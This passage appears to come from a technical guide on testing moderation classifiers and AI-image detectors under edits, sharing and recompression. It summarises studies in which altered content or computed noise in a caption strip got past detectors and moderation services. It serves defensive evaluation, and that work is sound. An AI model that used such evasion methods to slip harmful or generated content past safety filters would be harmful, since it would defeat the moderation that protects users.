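The text and image averages cover abusive content and weight every published rule equally. The audio averages also cover pornography and spam. The services may have changed since the tests.

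All three teams altered only harmful items that the service had caught in their original form. Every altered item that got through is therefore a robustness failure, but the failure rates exclude items the service had already missed. In the text study, Baidu's service caught 280 of 1,000 spam messages before any alteration, and combined alterations got about half of those 280 past it. The published rate covers these 140 or so new misses but not the 720 earlier ones. However, Baidu may define spam more narrowly than the people who compiled the messages.

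Some of the rates are less solid than they look:

- Wang and colleagues left one text rule out of their results table because no service or model had failed under it. Counting it as zero lowers Google's average from 56% to 52%.
- In the picture study, the originals were plain text and the altered copies were pictures, with no unaltered picture as a control. A service could therefore fail because it reads pictures badly in general. Google's service missed less than 10% under several rules, so this was probably not its main problem.
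- One audio service's spam results are all multiples of 1/13 or 1/26, which suggests that most of them come from only 13 clips. A single clip would then change the rate by almost 8 points.

People also rated whether the altered items were still harmful. The text study's average rating was 4.51 out of 5, but raters could produce that average by giving 12% of the sentences the lowest mark and the rest the highest. The share of items that clearly kept their label would be more useful than an average.

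Wang and colleagues also retrained a text classifier on 300 of the cases that had fooled it. Its failure rates fell from 12–81% to 0–6%, and its accuracy on ordinary text hardly changed. But the team used the same alteration rules before and after retraining, so the result is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle other kinds of alterations.

### Grids and random chains

The simplest search is a grid with one row for each change and one column for each strength. If six changes can each be off, mild or strong, the grid has 12 single-change tests. When a change has many possible strengths, the tester can find the weakest one that causes a failure by repeatedly halving the range. About seven runs are enough to search the 66 JPEG qualities from 30 to 95. But halving works only if a model that fails at one strength also fails at every greater strength, which isn't always true.

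The number of combinations grows much faster. Six changes applied in a fixed order, with three settings each (one of them "off"), give 3⁶ = 729 combinations, including the unaltered item. Running them all on 5,000 photographs takes 3.6 million model calls. If the order can vary too, there are 75,973 possible chains.

Testing random chains of edits is an alternative that takes little compute. If 1% of chains make the model fail on a photograph, 100 random chains have a 63% chance of including at least one that does, and 300 have a 95% chance. Random testing can also expose combinations the tester would not have thought to try.

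The first section used the same formula to get 64% for twenty attempts with a 5% chance of success each. The formula assumes the attempts are independent, but variants of the same photograph usually aren't, because some photographs are easy and others are borderline. In every row below, 5% of variants fail on average.

| How the failures are spread | Items with at least one failure in twenty variants |
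|---|---|
| Every item fails 5% of the time | 64% |
| Half the items fail 10% of the time, the rest never | 44% |
| A tenth of the items fail half the time, the rest never | 10% |
| 5% of the items always fail, the rest never | 5% |

Wan and Wang (2026) measured this clustering in *M3-Test*. They asked four multimodal models questions about pictures, altering the picture, the question or both. Five kinds of picture change and five kinds of text change, each at four strengths, gave 400 picture-and-text combinations per question. One model, Qwen2.5-VL, answered 540 questions correctly in their original form and under all 40 single changes. It failed only 0.51% of the combined tests on these questions, but 28.7% of the questions had at least one failure. If the failures had been independent, about 87% would have.

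The first percentage is close to an average robustness score, while the second shows how many questions someone could make a model answer wrongly by trying enough combinations. The models had only 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, so the figures for larger ones may be quite different.

### Covering every pair of settings

A pairwise design is a small set of tests that includes, for any two changes, every combination of their settings at least once. NIST, the US standards agency, calls such a set a covering array. In its example, four variables with two settings each have 16 combinations, but five tests cover every pair of settings.

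Six changes form 15 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of settings, so there are 135 combinations to cover. One test covers 15 of them, which means that at least nine tests are necessary. These twelve are enough (0 is off, 1 is mild and 2 is strong):

| Test | Crop | Filter | Caption | Emoji | Screenshot | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
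| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

For 5,000 photographs, this takes 60,000 model calls instead of 3.6 million. It makes sense to run the single changes first. If a strong crop alone makes the model fail, tests 2, 3, 9 and 12 will fail whatever else they contain, so they won't show whether the other pairs in them cause failures.

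Twelve tests can cover at most 240 of the 540 combinations of three settings, so they can easily miss a failure that occurs only when three particular changes are combined. NIST reports that covering combinations of up to six settings is enough to find all the errors in most software packages. That finding concerns conventional programs, and there is no strong reason to expect it to hold for neural networks.

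Wan and Wang compared a pairwise design with other ways of choosing tests. They had already run all 400 combinations, so they could count how many of the affected questions each method would have found with 25 tests per question.

| Choice of 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise design, average of 64 designs | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
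| Combinations that most often defeated the other models | 80% | 80% |

The pairwise design did only moderately better than chance. Its four factors were the kind and strength of the picture change and the kind and strength of the text change, and many failures occurred only when all four had particular values. Starting with the strongest changes worked better than even the best of the 64 designs.

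But testing only the strongest edits misses many failures. Of the questions Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly under all 25 maximum-strength combinations, it got 14% wrong under a weaker one. This is partly because Wan and Wang made a separate random draw for each strength, so a strong typing-error setting could skip a word that a milder one had changed. To measure the effect of strength alone, a tester would need to keep the position of the edit fixed.

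### Guided search

A guided search uses the model's earlier answers to choose the next test. Suppose each of the six changes has a mild and a strong setting. The program tries all 12 single changes and keeps the three that lower the model's score for the correct answer most. It then adds each remaining change, at both settings, to each of these three, which takes 30 runs. It keeps the three worst chains and adds a third change in the same way, which takes another 24. The search takes 66 runs in total, while testing every chain of up to three changes would take 1,092.

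However, if two changes are harmless alone but damaging together, the program may discard both in the first round. Adding a few random chains at each round reduces this problem. The program also needs a score, because a bare "allowed" or "blocked" doesn't show whether a change has brought the model closer to failing.

*DeepTest* (2017) combined image changes to test self-driving cars, and prioritized those that activated neurons earlier tests had not. *DeepEvolution* (2019) applied a series of changes to brightness, contrast, blur and sharpness, then moved or rotated the picture. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes later methods that cover combinations of neurons, and warns that they can require a lot of computation for large models. For robustness testing, searching directly for wrong answers is simpler, since activating new neurons doesn't necessarily reveal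 a fault.

The best result in the table of 25 tests also comes from a kind of guided search, which learns from other models' failures. This search is worth doing when the other models' results already exist. Wan and Wang estimate that testing a new model on 300 questions takes 10,000–13,000 calls, but collecting the other models' results from scratch takes at least 327,000.

Searches that use a model's weights find more failures than fixed rules, but they test different changes. In the audio study, Wang and colleagues compared their fixed rules with four searches that computed small changes to the sound. On an English model, the rules succeeded 57% of the time with one query. The best search that used the model's weights reached 91% with ten queries, while the two searches without weights reached 35% and 11%. Ten to 25 queries is very few for a search without weights, so the comparison understates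 what an attacker could do with more queries.

### A search through simulated platform processing

Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (April 2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, combined such a search with platform processing. They trained two detectors of AI-generated images, each with an AUC of about 0.99 on unaltered images. They then used a detector's weights to compute faint noise that would make it classify generated images as real. They confined the noise to a strip where a meme might have its caption, covering 22% of the picture's height, and changed each pixel value by at most 16 of 255 levels. During the search, they also applied random resizing, compression and screenshot-like distortion so that the noise would still work after similar processing.

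The results below are for one detector, with the noise in the bottom strip.

| Generated images | AUC | Called real |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.996 | 5.5% |
| One noise pattern for all images | 0.923 | 34.5% |
| A separate pattern for each image | 0.705 | 78.0% |

Searching separately for each image, rather than once for all images, more than doubled the share of generated images that the detector missed. Chains of ordinary edits can also be searched either way, so a report should state whether "the worst chain" was chosen once for the whole test set or separately for each item.

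These figures don't measure the effect of captions or platforms. The strip contained computed noise instead of text, and Budhkar and colleagues don't report how the detector performed after resizing and compression alone, so nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the noise.

Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. With separate patterns, the detector's reported accuracy is 88.5%, but a detector that misses 78% of the generated images can't exceed 61% accuracy on a test set that is half generated. A second results table, labelled as the same detector and strip, gives an AUC of 0.938, which is close to the result for the shared pattern and may belong to that test.

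The clean score may be inflated too, because the detectors could have learned to recognise enlargement. Budhkar and colleagues enlarged the real photographs, which came from STL-10, from 96 × 96 pixels to 224 × 224. The generated images came from Stable Diffusion, which normally produces larger images that have to be shrunk to that size. The test is still good evidence that a detector with a near-perfect clean score can be easy to defeat for someone who has its weights.

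### Shortening a failing chain

A search often ends with a long chain of edits, most of which don't contribute to the failure. For example, a classifier might no longer recognise the flooded street after a crop, a colour filter, a caption, a mock screenshot and JPEG compression at quality 60. The tester removes one edit at a time and restores it only if the classifier's answer becomes correct without it.

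| Run | Steps applied | Answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Filter, caption, screenshot, JPEG | Wrong | Drop the crop |
| 2 | Caption, screenshot, JPEG | Wrong | Drop the filter |
| 3 | Screenshot, JPEG | Right | Restore the caption |
| 4 | Caption, JPEG | Wrong | Drop the screenshot |
| 5 | Caption | Right | Restore the JPEG step |
| 6 | JPEG | Right | Keep both |

Run 6 is necessary because run 3 removed the caption while the screenshot was still there. Six runs have reduced five steps to two, and the failure needs both. The tester can then weaken each step, for example by raising the JPEG quality until the model answers correctly. Wan and Wang give a real example of a failure that needs two edits. Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when they either slightly blurred a picture or replaced a few letters in the question with similar-looking characters, but it answered "Brown" when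 they did both.

The tester has to keep all other settings fixed while removing edits from the chain. If removing the crop also moves the caption, two things have changed at once. The model should also keep giving the same wrong answer, since otherwise the shortened chain may reproduce a different failure. Removing the edits in a different order may lead to another short chain, so it makes sense to repeat the process from the other end.

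Some failures occur only because a score was borderline or the grading was wrong. When Wan and Wang reran the cases that the two Qwen models had failed, about 90% failed again, while less than 1% of a matched set of correct answers became wrong. They also reviewed 71 of the failures by hand and judged 57 (80%) to be valid. Both checks are worth doing before investigating causes.

### Grouping failures by cause

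Shortened chains of edits are much easier to group, because a hundred long chains may all reduce to "caption plus compression". The tester can sort them by the remaining edits, the model's wrong answer and the kind of content. AugLy's metadata helps with this, since Papakipos and Bitton designed it for comparing a model's performance by type and intensity of edit.

Each group of failures should show the number of original items as well as the number of failing files. Qwen2.5-VL's 1,111 failures in the combined tests came from only 155 questions, an average of about seven each. A developer who saw only the total number of failures might think the problem is much broader than it is.

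Wan and Wang also calculated a failure rate for each pair of changes, using only cases where the model had passed with each change on its own. Blur combined with neighbouring-key typing errors was the worst pair for both Qwen models, with failure rates of 4.0% and 2.4%. Testers can use these rates to decide which pairs to investigate, but not to determine why the model fails.

To test a suspected cause, the tester removes it and checks whether the whole group recovers, as with the plain grey canvas for screenshots. Comparing services can also help. In the audio study, one change made a single service miss 98–100% of the clips in all three categories, while the other commercial services missed at most 23%. Because the failure hardly depended on the content, it may come from how that service decodes or prepares the sound, and retraining the classifier might not fix it.

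### How often a failure will occur in use

A confirmed failure proves that the model gives the wrong answer for at least one acceptable version of an item. That can be enough reason to fix it, especially if someone could repeat the failure deliberately. It doesn't show how many uploads the failure will affect, because the search was designed to find failures.

In a rough comparison using the picture study's data, Google's service missed 56% of abusive items when all 21 rules had equal weight, but about 35% when each rule was weighted by how often Wang and colleagues found that alteration in real pictures. The most common alteration appeared in 46% of the deliberately altered pictures, and Google's service missed 6% of the test items with it. Each of seven rules was based on a single picture.

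Even the 35% figure isn't an estimate for real traffic, because the 240 pictures were ones that researchers could find online, which probably over-represent alterations that had already got past a filter. An estimate needs a test in which each edit appears as often as it does in real traffic. If a guided search finds a chain of edits that defeats a model 40% of the time but occurs in one upload in 10,000, that chain causes 40 errors per million uploads. Light recompression that defeats the model 1% of the time but occurs in 60% of uploads causes 6,000.

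If a search tests 300 randomly drawn pairs of an item and a chain of edits and finds no failures, the rule used earlier for broken labels gives an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate. A guided search gives no such limit, because its tests aren't a random sample. The limit also holds only while people keep making the same edits. A chain that occurs once in 10,000 uploads can become common within days if users learn that it works.

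## Generated tests compared with hand-made sets and really shared files

Edits from a library are a programmer's approximation of what users and platforms do to files. Testers can check them against two other kinds of test. An ad hoc test set is a fixed set of altered examples that people made by hand or collected online for one evaluation. In controlled sharing, the tester uploads files of known origin to real platforms and downloads the results.

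| | Library augmentations | Ad hoc test set | Controlled sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any edit that someone can program | Whatever the editors or collectors included | Only what the chosen platforms do |
| Known cause of failure | Yes, if each change runs alone | Rarely | Partly: the tester knows the platform but not all its steps |
| Repeatability | Exact, even on new pictures | Exact only for the saved files | Exact only for the saved files |
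| Realism | Depends on the imitation | High for each item, doubtful for the mix | High for platforms, low for users' edits |
| Certainty of labels | High, if the change preserves the label | High for edited files, often low for found ones | High |
| Cost | Mostly computing time | Editing or labelling by hand | Uploading by hand or within platform limits |
| Ageing | Settings age, but are easy to change | Fixed when people made or collected it | Fixed on the day of upload |

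Libraries can produce the widest range of edits, but many published tests use few of them. *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) tests detectors under blur, noise, central crops and JPEG compression, each at three strengths, but not under captions or screenshots. Li and colleagues complain that robustness tests of detectors usually cover only resizing, JPEG and blur, and that some use only JPEG quality 90. Controlled sharing also has gaps, because the shared files won't have captions unless the tester adds them before uploading.

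With all three kinds of test, a tester can run the same saved files on a new model. Only an editing library can also apply the same edit to new pictures or repeat it with one setting changed, whereas a platform may process next month's upload differently.

### RRDataset: eight services and four ways of recapturing an image

The largest losses reported in the first section came from RRDataset, which Li and colleagues built from 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images. In each class, 6,000 images show subjects such as war, disasters, politics and medicine, and the rest show everyday life.

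Every image went through some combination of Telegram, WeChat, Facebook, QQ, WhatsApp, X, Instagram and Tinder. Ten per cent of the images were sent twice, 25% three times, 25% four times, 25% five times and 15% six times. That averages 4.1 transmissions per image, or about 82,000 in total.

They also re-digitised the images, choosing with equal probability among scanning a colour print, photographing a print, photographing a screen and photographing a projection. The table gives each detector's accuracy on the original files and the change in percentage points under each condition, rounded to whole numbers.

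| Detector | Generated: original | Shared | Re-digitised | Real: original | Shared | Re-digitised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT-ConvB | 94 | −1 | −29 | 96 | 0 | +1 |
| DIRE | 90 | +1 | −88 | 98 | 0 | +1 |
| DNF | 91 | 0 | −91 | 99 | −5 | +1 |
| AIDE | 79 | −4 | −3 | 79 | 0 | +4 |
| GramNet | 81 | −2 | −2 | 75 | +1 | −13 |
| CNNSpot | 72 | −7 | −29 | 89 | 0 | −2 |
| LNP | 83 | −45 | −51 | 89 | 0 | +2 |
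| Fredect | 80 | −21 | −33 | 76 | +6 | −6 |
| NPR | 49 | −21 | −11 | 96 | +1 | −4 |
| Fusing | 87 | −80 | −56 | 92 | +7 | −18 |
| SAFE | 98 | −97 | −96 | 88 | +11 | +11 |
| Freq-Net | 76 | −72 | −39 | 82 | +16 | −4 |
| F3Net | 66 | −14 | −35 | 71 | +4 | +4 |
| UnivFD | 65 | −20 | −29 | 65 | +6 | +11 |
| C2P-CLIP | 17 | +12 | +1 | 98 | +2 | −7 |
| SSP | 61 | −21 | −29 | 65 | +6 | +15 |
| LGrad | 51 | −32 | −36 | 81 | +11 | +7 |

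On generated images, accuracy fell by a median of 20 points after sharing and 33 after re-digitisation. AIDE was the steadiest detector overall, but it started at only 79%. DRCT-ConvB had the highest average accuracy across all six columns, 89.6%, despite losing 29 points on re-digitised fakes. Accuracy that starts low also has less room to fall. C2P-CLIP improved after sharing but still found only 29% of the generated images.

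All of these detectors except C2P-CLIP had been trained further on part of RRDataset. The losses may differ for a detector that has never seen such material.

Li and colleagues also tested ten multimodal language models, all since replaced by newer ones. GPT-4o's accuracy on generated images fell from 96% to 79% after sharing and to 69% after re-digitisation, but four of the ten models improved after sharing. Many of these scores equal simple fractions (76.92% is 10/13, and 28.57% is 2/7), which suggests each model was tested on only a few dozen images per condition. If so, differences of a few points are meaningless.

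Before seeing any examples, 192 human participants were also about 14 points less accurate on shared or re-digitised images than on originals. Their accuracy on shared images rose by 11–13 points after they looked at a few examples, though some of the gain may come from practice.

RRDataset is good evidence that repeated sharing can make a detector fail, but poor evidence of why. As *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* points out, it doesn't include the intermediate copies, so readers can't tell whether SAFE failed at the first upload or the sixth. The re-digitisation figures likewise combine four quite different methods.

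### Finding the step that does the damage

*TrueFake* shared each image only once per platform, so its results are easier to trace to a cause. Dell'Anna and colleagues trained six detectors on unshared images and tested them on files from Facebook, X and Telegram. The table shows the proportion of generated images detected by NPR, which looks at relations between neighbouring pixels.

| Generator | Image size | Not shared | X | Telegram | Facebook |
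|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 512 × 512 | 43% | 43% | 6% | 8% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 768 × 768 | 41% | 42% | 11% | 11% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 1,024 × 1,024 | 100% | 62% | 32% | 21% |
| FLUX.1 | 1,024 × 1,024 | 86% | 18% | 5% | 3% |

X does not alter images of up to 768 × 768 pixels, so the first two rows contain a natural control. For all six detectors, scores on these images were within two points of the scores on unshared images, so differences that small elsewhere in the results are probably noise.

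X shrinks only images wider than 1,200 pixels, so it recompressed the FLUX.1 images without resizing them. NPR's detection rate still fell from 86% to 18%. Under their resizing rules, Telegram and Facebook wouldn't have resized the 512-pixel images either, and NPR missed nearly all of those. Unless the platforms do something else to the files, recompression alone was enough to make the detector miss most of these images. We can't conclude the same about 4,000-pixel photographs, because all three platforms shrink them a lot.

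Detectors can also make opposite errors on the same platform. After Facebook's processing, NPR classified every real portrait correctly but missed most of the fakes. MISLNet's accuracy on real portraits fell from 99% to 41%, while its detection of images from StyleGAN3, an older face generator, rose from zero to 78%. A tester who had shared only generated images would have thought that Facebook's processing made MISLNet more accurate.

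Dell'Anna and colleagues describe Facebook as more disruptive than Telegram or X. Most of their results support this, but their own detector, R50-E2P, identified 61% of StyleGAN3 images shared on Facebook, compared with 14% on Telegram and 8% on X. There may be no single harshest platform to use as a worst case.

### Labels, cost and ageing

When testers upload their own files, they know which ones are generated. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024) used both uploaded test pictures and pictures that users had chosen themselves. The researchers uploaded 10,000 generated and 10,000 real faces as Twitter profile pictures and downloaded them again, so they knew each picture's label. For the users' own pictures, they had to assume that certain accounts were unlikely to use fakes. If 1% of the pictures from those accounts were generated, a perfect detector would appear to have a false-positive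 rate of 1%.

Generated tests take little effort to make, but running them can require a lot of computing. *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* left one slow competitor out of its robustness test because running it repeatedly would have taken too much computing. Hand editing takes more time per picture. At three minutes each, the 4,040 manual queries in the final phase of the Image Similarity Challenge would take about 200 hours.

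Sharing images takes effort, and sharing videos soon runs into upload limits. Montibeller and colleagues recommend uploading at least 30 videos per resolution to estimate a platform's compression. They repeatedly drew subsets from 54 videos and found that the estimates stabilized at about 30 videos. If they drew without replacement, the estimates had to converge as the subsets approached all 54 videos, so 30 may be too few for more varied material.

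All three kinds of test become outdated, but a developer can update a generated test by changing a setting, while a set of shared files needs new uploads. Dell'Anna and colleagues write that *TrueFace*, an earlier collection of shared face images, quickly became outdated as generators and platforms changed.

Hand-made test sets become outdated especially quickly if their makers select items that current models get wrong. ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that the classifier ResNet-50 misclassified, was hard mainly for that kind of model. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) found that classifiers weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among stronger classifiers, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A.

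### Several online copies of one picture

A fact-checker often finds dozens of copies of a viral picture, and a detector may give each a different score. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* proposes QuAD, which combines the scores and gives degraded copies less weight.

The starting point is the detector's logit for each copy, which is positive for "generated" and negative for "real". Adding up the logits would be the right way to combine them if the copies were independent and the detector well calibrated. But a badly compressed copy can get a confident wrong score. QuAD therefore estimates each copy's quality *q* with a separate model that needs no original for comparison. It then uses development images to learn how the logits of real and generated pictures are distributed at each quality. If these distributions are normal, with means *μ*₀ (real) and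 *μ*₁ (generated) and standard deviations *σ*₀ and *σ*₁, a logit *l* becomes

*l̂* = (*l* − *μ*₀)²/2*σ*₀² − (*l* − *μ*₁)²/2*σ*₁² + ln(*σ*₀/*σ*₁).

The means and standard deviations all depend on *q*. When quality is poor, the two distributions overlap and *l̂* is close to zero.

In an invented example, a good copy has a logit of 1. At that quality, the mean logit is −2 for real files and 2 for generated ones, with standard deviations of 1, so the corrected logit is 4.5 − 0.5 = 4. Three poor copies each have a logit of −1.2. At their quality, the means are −1.5 and −0.5, with the same standard deviations, so each corrected logit is −0.2. The raw logits add up to −2.6, which indicates a real file, but the corrected ones add up to 3.4, which indicates a generated one.

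The table gives balanced accuracy averaged over six detectors, on the simulated copies in AncesTree and the web copies in ReWIND.

| Copies used for the decision | AncesTree | ReWIND |
|---|---|---|
| One at random | 70.7% | 63.4% |
| All, with a plain average | 73.2% | 63.0% |
| The one with the best estimated quality | 77.3% | 66.1% |
| All, corrected by QuAD | 81.6% | 70.3% |

A plain average of all the web copies was no better than picking one at random. QuAD helped by about seven points, even though it was fitted only on simulated copies. However, the CO-SPY detector scored lower with QuAD (62.3%) than with the plain average (65.7%).

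The paper also reports 67.3% for using the earliest copy found, a method from earlier work. That figure is doubtful because the published results for the earliest copy and the largest copy are identical for five of the six detectors, so one set of numbers was probably pasted over the other. QuAD cannot help with a picture's first upload, when no other copies exist, and its developers have not yet studied people who plant misleading copies.

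### Do synthetic changes predict anything about real ones?

An older objection to all testing with programmed changes comes from Taori and colleagues, who tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, such as noise, blur and JPEG compression. Others were natural, meaning unmodified pictures that people had collected differently from the original test set. One of these, ImageNetV2, came from repeating ImageNet's collection process.

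More accurate models usually do better on any test set, so Taori and colleagues measured what they call effective robustness:

*ρ*(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − *β*(acc₁(*f*))

Here acc₁ is model *f*'s accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new one, and *β* is the accuracy that ordinary models with the same acc₁ achieve on the new set. Suppose ordinary models with 80% on the standard set get 68% on the new one, and those with 90% get 79%. A model that gets 80% on the standard set and 75% on the new one has an effective robustness of +7 points. A model that gets 90% and 76% has an effective robustness of −3 points, although it is slightly more accurate than the first model on the new pictures.

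Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between effective robustness to synthetic corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one accounted for about 6% of the variation in the other. They averaged many corruptions together, and they say that particular synthetic changes might still predict particular natural ones. Brightness and Gaussian blur predicted results on new datasets better than most corruptions did, but models trained on those two changes were not noticeably more robust on those datasets.

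*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) tested models on real blurry photographs and found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C's artificial corruptions also helped on these. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the size of the set as 1,000 pictures, which came from searching Flickr for an object's name and the word "blurry". This is decent evidence that artificial corruptions can show which methods help against real blur, but it doesn't establish that the methods help by the same amount on both.

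Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, found much higher correlations. Across 21 models, the loss on ImageNet-C had a correlation above 0.85 with the loss on ImageNetV2, as did the score on ImageNet-P, a related set that measures how often a model's answer changes between successive, slightly altered versions of a picture. But they measured each loss as the drop in accuracy, without subtracting the drop that a model's clean accuracy would predict. They say the clean accuracies were comparable, but the models range from the small ResNet-18 to a large ResNeXt-101 with extra training data, so differences in general quality probably explain a good part of the correlation.

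Laugros and colleagues' other result is more useful for designing a test. They sorted 40 corruptions into six families, putting two in the same family if training on one tended to help with the other. Sets of six corruptions from only two families had an average correlation of 0.67 with five natural test sets. Taking one from each family raised it to 0.72 without adding any corruptions, and taking three from each raised it to 0.75. The gains are modest, but they favour spreading a test across families over adding another kind of blur.

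### When the synthetic change copies a known process

The objection is weaker when a test imitates platform processing. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs, and artificial blur cannot reproduce a different photographer's choice of subject. But a platform's resizing and recompression are file operations, so a program can copy them and the tester can compare the result with a real download. The objection still applies fully to every other difference between a test and real traffic, including new subjects, new generators and edits that users have not yet invented.

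There is little direct evidence on how well such imitations work as tests. Montibeller and colleagues used them only for training. Running their original detectors on imitated copies of the test videos could have provided some evidence.

AncesTree and ReWIND give the closest comparison because the same six detectors ran on both. These are the balanced accuracies on one randomly chosen copy of each picture.

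| Detector | Simulated copies (AncesTree) | Web copies (ReWIND) |
|---|---|---|
| B-Free | 88.4% | 78.4% |
| D3 | 74.5% | 66.4% |
| CO-SPY | 74.4% | 64.4% |
| CoDE | 65.9% | 57.2% |
| DMID | 63.3% | 55.9% |
| DRCT | 57.9% | 57.8% |

The top three detectors are in the same order in the simulation and on ReWIND, and the rank correlation is 0.83. The order of the bottom three differs, but their ReWIND scores are within two points of each other, a gap too small to rank them reliably with 162 source pictures. So the simulation was good enough for picking the best detector.

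The simulation overestimated accuracy by about seven points on average. This could be because web copies went through more edits than the simulation included, or because the source pictures were different. ReWIND has no clean originals to score, so nobody can calculate how much accuracy the detectors lost to sharing.

### Validating a generated test

To validate the simulation properly, the tester scores several models on original files, copies of the same files downloaded from the platform, and simulated copies. The test set should exclude any files used to tune the simulation. The files should also have realistic sizes, since *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an early version of the ImageNet-C paper, found that results on 32 × 32 images did not predict robustness on larger ones.

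The following numbers are invented. They show the accuracy of four models, with the loss in brackets.

| Model | Originals | Really shared | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 96% | 74% (22) | 85% (11) | 88% (8) |
| Q | 94% | 84% (10) | 89% (5) | 78% (16) |
| R | 90% | 82% (8) | 86% (4) | 80% (10) |
| S | 88% | 72% (16) | 80% (8) | 66% (22) |
| Average loss | | 14 | 7 | 14 |

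Simulation A ranks the models in the same order as real sharing does, but every loss it measures is half the true size. It can help a buyer choose model Q, but it would badly underestimate errors after launch. The tester should look for a missing step, such as a resize, before making the compression stronger.

Simulation B matches the real average loss exactly, but a buyer who relied on it would choose P, which ranks third after real sharing. The simulation's rank correlation with the real results is 0.2, lower than the 0.4 for the clean scores. A tester who compared only the average losses would have accepted it. The clean ranking is a useful baseline because a simulation that predicts the real order no better than the clean scores doesn't help in choosing a model.

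Four models are too few for a firm conclusion, since a random ordering would match the real one 1 time in 24. If more models aren't available, the tester can compare a model's verdicts file by file. Suppose a model gets 1,000 originals right, then fails on both the downloaded and simulated copies of 120 files, on only the downloaded copy of 90, and on only the simulated copy of 20. Its accuracy drops by 21 points on the downloaded copies and 14 points on the simulated ones, and the simulation reproduces 120 of the 210 real failures, or 57%. The tester can then examine the other 90 files to find what the simulation leaves out.

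With the paired formula from the section on measuring losses, the seven-point gap between the two losses has a 95% interval of about ±2 points. With 100 files and the same proportions, the interval would be about ±6. A hundred uploads are enough to spot a missing resize by comparing pixels, but checking whether the losses agree in size takes closer to a thousand. When the platform changes its processing, the tester has to upload a fresh batch and repeat the comparison.
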